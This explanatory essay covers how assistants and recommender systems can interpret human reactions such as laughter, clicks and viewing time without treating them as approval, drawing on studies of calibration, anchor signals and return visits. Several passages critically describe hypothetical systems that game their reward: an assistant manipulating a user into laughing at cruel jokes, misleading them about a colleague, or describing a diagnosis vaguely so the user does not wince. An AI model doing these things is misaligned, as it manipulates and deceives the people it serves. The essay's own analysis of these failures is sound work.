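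It isn't always wrong to bypass someone's judgment. People go to comedy shows hoping to laugh before they have had time to think. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), on robots that adapt to their users, suggests that a robot may influence people if it does so openly, helps them toward their own goals and lets them knowingly refuse. Influence becomes a problem when the aims of the system or its designers displace the user's reflective interests. By this standard, a user who asks for a comedian has no complaint about laughing helplessly, but the user who asked for the cruel jokes to stop can object if the assistant learns to get them laughing again by chuckling.

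In one respect, manipulated approval does more damage than a manipulated reaction. A user whom the assistant has tricked into laughing can still ask it to stop, but one whom it has misled into thinking that the colleague enjoys the jokes will probably see no reason to ask. Reactions are easier to produce without the user's judgment, but the user can still use that judgment to correct the system, provided that the developers don't give more weight to the laughs.

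## Ways to use reactions without counting them as approval

How much weight a laugh should get depends on what the developers use it for. If a laugh only prompts the assistant to ask a question, a misreading wastes a few seconds of the user's time, but if the assistant learns only from laughter, the same misreading can change every joke it tells. The table lists five designs, starting with the one that gives a reaction the least weight.

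| Use of the reaction | What must be true | What the person must agree to | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cue to ask | Reactions tend to come when an answer would be useful | Sensing, and occasional questions | The system asks too often, or when people answer hastily |
| A brake | Wrongly pausing does much less harm than wrongly continuing | Sensing, with a way to resume | People freeze and show nothing, or the system drops hard but useful subjects |
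| A calibrated predictor | Stated judgments from a fair sample show what the reaction means, and its meaning hasn't changed since | Recording, and use of the record to estimate their views | Selective replies or a change in the system make the estimates wrong |
| One term in a reward | Other terms cover what the reaction misses, and developers have tested the weight | Letting their reactions change the system, with a way to stop this | The system sacrifices other goals to get the reaction |
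| The sole reward | The person wants the reaction itself, and the system has no objectionable way to cause it | A specific choice to be guided by their reactions, which they can cancel | The system causes the reaction by any means it finds |

### Asking and pausing

Kate Candon, a doctoral student at Yale who studies how robots learn from people, first worked with reactions alone and now combines them with direct feedback. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), she describes an online study in which people played a version of Space Invaders with an artificial teammate while a camera recorded their faces. The recordings predicted fairly well which of the teammate's behaviors people preferred. But one player who looked confused and upset had just lost a life for the first time and wasn't reacting to her teammate.

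In a later study, players could press a button to tell a small robot whether it was doing a good job, but they didn't press it much because they were busy playing. Constant reminders would have annoyed them and perhaps made them play worse, so Candon suggests that a robot could treat a reaction as a cue to ask for feedback. If the robot had asked the upset player about its behavior, she could have told it that something else was the problem.

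The joking assistant could likewise ask whether the user wants more jokes like the last one. It should probably wait until the user stops laughing, since a yes given while laughing may express only amusement. It could also ask about a kind of joke rather than a single one, so that one answer covers many cases.

Treating a reaction as a signal to stop gives it more weight, because the system acts before the person has said anything. A robot combing someone's hair stops when they flinch, much as researchers in England must stop when a person who can't consent shows signs of resistance. If the person can speak, the robot should then ask whether to go on, and follow the answer.

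Developers should be careful about training a system on how often users' reactions make it pause. If every pause counts against an assistant, it may stop raising useful subjects, as with the dental reminders. It could also learn to avoid making users wince while still harming them, for example by describing a diagnosis so vaguely that the user doesn't realize it is serious.

### The inversion problem

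A predictor uses someone's reaction to a system's behavior to estimate what they would say about that behavior. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) explains why predicting the reaction itself isn't enough, using the example of a smart pantry. The owner used to buy a few small bags of Doritos, but the pantry restocks according to what they eat, so it buys bigger bags. It correctly predicts what the owner will eat, but the owner bought it so that it would learn what they wanted in the kitchen.

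Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues compare the pantry's designers to a submarine crew using sonar. The crew can't see the surrounding water, but they can time echoes and use the physics of sound to calculate distances. Developers need a similar account of how preferences produce behavior so that they can infer preferences from behavior. More data on eating would improve the pantry's predictions of eating, but it wouldn't give developers this account.

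Developers can survey a small sample of people to learn how their behavior relates to their answers. The survey might show that 50-year-olds regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week but teenage athletes mostly don't. An AI system that stocks a pantry could then apply this to owners who never took the survey. Developers can also compare quick behaviors with more deliberate ones. If people often click on a certain kind of article but seldom finish it, those clicks need more careful interpretation than clicks on articles that people read to the end.

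The inference can help even if it is imperfect. People click on the top search results partly because they are at the top, and search engines improved their rankings by correcting for this. A pantry that stocked all the fruit its owner ate, but treated their taste for Doritos as uncertain, would already be better than the original.

### Calibrating long viewings

Suppose an app records 1,000 long viewings of street-fight videos. It picks 100 of them at random and asks the viewers whether the time was well spent. All 100 reply, and 35 say yes. The estimate is therefore 35%, with a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points:

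0.35 ± 1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.35 ± 0.09

This gives a range of about 26% to 44%. If the app repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the ranges it calculated this way would contain the true share. It can estimate that about 350 of the 1,000 viewers thought their time was well spent. If it had counted every long viewing as approval, it would have been wrong about most of the viewers.

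The app also needs to ask people who watched only briefly whether their time was well spent. If 20% of them say yes, compared with 35% of people who watched for a long time, a long viewing is some evidence of approval, and the app could score long viewings at 0.35 and short ones at 0.20. If 35% of both groups say yes, viewing time is not evidence of approval.

Now suppose that the app instead shows the question after all 1,000 long viewings and counts whatever replies it gets. The true share is still 35%, but 20% of the satisfied viewers reply and only 4% of the others do. That makes 70 replies of yes and 26 of no:

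70 ÷ (70 + 26) ≈ 73%

The same formula now gives a range of about 64% to 82%, which doesn't include the true figure. Showing the question to a million viewers would narrow the range around the same wrong answer, because the formula accounts for chance variation in sampling but not for who chooses to reply.

A random sample doesn't fully solve this if people ignore the question. If only 40 of the 100 reply and 22 of them say yes, that is 55% of those who replied. But the share for all 100 could be anywhere from 22%, if all the silent viewers would have said no, to 82%, if they would all have said yes. The app could follow up with some of the silent viewers to narrow this range.

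Platforms already do something similar on a large scale. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop where five of seven platforms said they surveyed users about individual items. Several had built models to predict other users' answers. At one platform, the predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, accounting for roughly 4% of the variation. Such predictions may improve a ranking of millions of posts, but they are a poor guide to what any one person thinks of any one post. Accuracy also differed between subjects, such as cats and politics, so the app shouldn't apply its 35% to cooking videos without asking about those too.

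### One rare signal that explains the others

A platform can also calibrate how it interprets common behaviors against a rare one it trusts more. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) did this for Twitter notifications in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, using three days of data from millions of users. They treated whether a person valued a notification as a yes-or-no variable they could not observe directly. Their trusted signal, which they call an anchor, was a press of the "See less often" button. They assumed nobody presses it on a notification they value.

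A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose Twitter sends 1,000 notifications and its engineers assume that people value half of them. People press "See less often" on 50. All 50 presses must come from the 500 unwanted notifications, so an unwanted notification has a 10% chance of a press. Suppose also that people open 400 of the notifications and press the button on 16 of these, which is 4%. If opening a notification doesn't itself affect the chance of a press, the share of opened notifications that people valued is

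1 − (0.04 ÷ 0.10) = 60%

If people reply to 100 notifications and press the button on only 2 of them, the same calculation gives 80%. Replying to a notification is then better evidence of value than opening it.

This simple version failed on the real data, because people often open a notification to find out what it is before pressing the button. If 48 of the 50 presses had come after an opening, the press rate among opened notifications would be 12%, and the formula would give an impossible −20%. The researchers' simplest model produced negative values for almost every behavior. They fixed this by letting the chance of a press depend on whether the person had opened or clicked the notification. The corrected model estimated the probability that a person valued a notification at 65% after a click, 80% if they lingered on the tweet for more than 6 seconds, 93% after a reply and 95% if they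 lingered for more than 12 seconds.

These percentages depend partly on the assumption that people value half of all notifications. If the engineers in the example had assumed 80%, opening would have scored 84% and replying 92%. The order would be the same, so the method can help to rank notifications, but it can't measure how many people valued. Milli and colleagues also assumed that people valued none of the notifications that Twitter sent at random. They checked that the results were plausible, for example that favoriting a tweet counted for more than clicking on it, but they didn't compare the results with what people said.

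Evidence from Facebook gives the method some support. According to Cunningham and colleagues, users there chose negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. But when Facebook used light negative feedback, such as closing a post, to predict what people would dislike, the new ranking raised users' ratings of whether posts were worth their time by 3.3%.

The main weakness of such buttons is that few people use them. At most platforms in the workshop, no more than a few percent of users used controls other than following an account. If people who dislike street fights watch videos of them to the end and never look for a button, a platform could wrongly conclude that they like the videos. Someone may also press "See less often" on a notification they value, just because they get too many.

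### Whether people come back

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose ignoring what people do during a visit and looking at when they return. They assume that impulse brings people back soon or not at all, while real value keeps bringing them back for longer. In their model, a person's rate of visiting at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ [a₁β₁ exp(−β₁(t − t′)) + a₂β₂ exp(−β₂(t − t′))]

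Here μ is how often the person would visit anyway, and the sum runs over past visits, each at time t′. A past visit leads on average to a₁ further visits through impulse and a₂ through value. The parameters β₁ and β₂ determine how quickly the impulse and value effects fade, with β₁ larger than β₂.

The table uses β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, as in most of the researchers' simulations, and measures time in days. It compares a moreish visit (a₁ = 0.4, a₂ = 0.1) with a useful one (a₁ = 0.1, a₂ = 0.4).

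| Time since the visit | Extra visits per day after a moreish visit | Extra visits per day after a useful visit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| One day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Two days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Each visit leads to half an extra visit in total, so the platform has to distinguish the visits by the timing of returns rather than the number. The model compares what a person saw on many visits with how soon they came back, and learns which kinds of content have a lasting effect. The platform can then recommend those.

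Agarwal and colleagues proved that the two effects can be separated with enough data if the effects fade at different speeds, the person has seen sufficiently varied content, and the platform's choice of content doesn't depend on when the person visited before. The last condition is hard to guarantee in a recommender that keeps learning from its users.

The researchers tested the method only on simulated data. It worked when the effects faded at clearly different speeds. In those cases, recommending by lasting effect gave the simulated user much more value than recommending by engagement. One test used about a million visits by a single simulated user, more than any real person would make, but the researchers suggest that a platform could pool data from people who behave alike.

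Even with enough data, the method would measure only which content has a lasting effect on visits. Attributing that effect to value is an assumption, because people may also return for months out of habit or because their friends use the app. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addiction. A platform could test the assumption by asking people whether they are glad to be back.

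### Videos that people merely put up with

A reaction directly changes what a system does when it is one term in a reward or helps decide which examples count as successes. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) changed how a Chinese video platform labeled its users' clicks. They define hesitation as being unsure whether something interests you, and tolerance as continuing with it after realizing that it doesn't. In their surveys, mostly of people from a site for software developers, 94% had hesitated over a recommendation, and 59% said that spending a long time on something and then finding they weren't interested left them frustrated or feeling they had wasted their time.

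The platform had previously counted every click as a success. Zou and colleagues counted a click as a success only if the person then watched more of the video than they did on average, and as tolerance if they watched less. In one version, the recommender treated tolerance as a failure, like a video that nobody clicked on. In the other, it treated tolerance as a weak success, which counted for less the sooner the person stopped watching.

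They tested each version for a week on two groups of 80,000 users. The share of users who returned the next day rose in all four groups, by an average of 0.15% to 0.67%. Daily changes ranged from −1.82% to +2.70%, so chance could explain at least the smaller gains. Time on the platform fell by 1.2% to 1.8% in three groups and barely changed in the fourth. If the gains are real, the platform lost some viewing time that users didn't need.

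However, the label doesn't quite match the definition. Someone who stops a video early may have found the answer they wanted, and someone who sits through a bad video counts as interested. A viewer who can't look away from a street fight would also count as a success. Coming back the next day isn't strong evidence of approval either, because in Agarwal and colleagues' model, some of the impulse may not have faded by then. Zou and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they were more satisfied.

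Developers also have to choose how much each term counts, and a short test can mislead them. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed some of its quality measures, such as those against clickbait, from a random group's feeds. After a month, these people were more active than other users by most metrics, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube moved "trashy" videos down its rankings, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above a comparison group's.

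If a user asks for an end to cruel jokes, it would be safer for the assistant to rule them out altogether and use laughter only to choose among other jokes, because enough laughs can outweigh any fixed penalty. The assistant could then learn whether the user prefers puns or absurd stories without learning to mock the colleague.

### When a reaction is the only reward

If someone asks a robot to make them laugh for ten minutes, laughter could reasonably be its only reward. The person wants to laugh, the session is short, and they can end it at any time. The developers should still limit what the robot can do, so that it doesn't learn to tickle people who don't want to be tickled. Afterward, they should discard what the robot learned or ask the person's permission before using it with anyone else, because the person agreed only to a performance for themselves.

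A general-purpose assistant rarely meets these conditions. People use it for many things besides amusement, and what it learns from one user may affect others. Its developers would need other measures of success even if every user had agreed to let it learn from their laughter.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI say about engagement

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic intends its assistant, Claude, to behave. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging, so that people return because Claude improves their lives and not because they feel compelled to. It also says that relying on Claude can be acceptable when people would endorse that reliance on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it.

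OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company intends to optimize responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site." This allows long sessions that benefit users, but someone has to decide which sessions those are. Under Anthropic's test of reflection, the answer depends on the user's own considered view, which Claude has to guess if it doesn't ask. Under either approach, a laugh or a long conversation wouldn't be enough to show that an assistant was doing well.

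Training may not achieve these intentions. Anthropic states in *Claude's new constitution* that the document directly shapes Claude's behavior but that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. A company could check by asking a random sample of users, some time after their conversations, whether they were glad they had spent the time.

### Is asking too much trouble?

Most of these designs depend on asking people what they think, which takes time, but a large platform can ask very little of each person. In the street-fight video example, 1,000 replies would reduce the margin of error from 9 points to 3. An app with a million users that questioned 1,000 of them each day would reach each person about once every three years.

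A personal assistant needs to know what its own user wants, so it can't spread its questions over many people. Candon thinks people would stop using a home robot if they still had to correct it about the same thing after three days. An assistant should therefore remember the answers it gets, and ask mainly when the answer would change what it does. When it doesn't ask, its default settings matter a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document on a setting that hides the number of likes. Only 0.72% of people turned the setting on themselves, but 35% left it on when it was on by default. The default affected the result so much that the company couldn't treat either figure as a simple count of what users wanted.

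### Do people give flattering answers?

People may also answer surveys according to what they would like to be true of themselves. Someone might say they want documentaries but watch street fights. But people don't always give the respectable answer, and in the Twitter audit their stated preferences favored their own political side. People may reply more frankly in a private survey than to an interviewer. Researchers sometimes ask indirectly, such as by asking whether a post would make other people angry. Platforms find that people often answer this differently from whether the post made them angry themselves, but the two questions are also about different people's reactions.

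The company that writes a survey question can bias the answers. Workshop participants found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and noted that "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube has used a scale of mostly favorable options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding," to separate mild approval from strong. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify something it already wanted to do. Publishing the question, along with the results from the other wordings tried, would make this harder.

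How much a self-flattering answer matters depends on what the developers use it for. If they want to know whether someone enjoys watching street fights, an answer that hides the enjoyment is wrong, and viewing time can help correct it. But a viewer who asks the app to stop showing fights has made a request. They may have made it partly to think better of themselves, as people often do when they ask a friend not to offer them cigarettes. The app can later ask whether they still want fights hidden, but it shouldn't show them fights to test whether they meant it.
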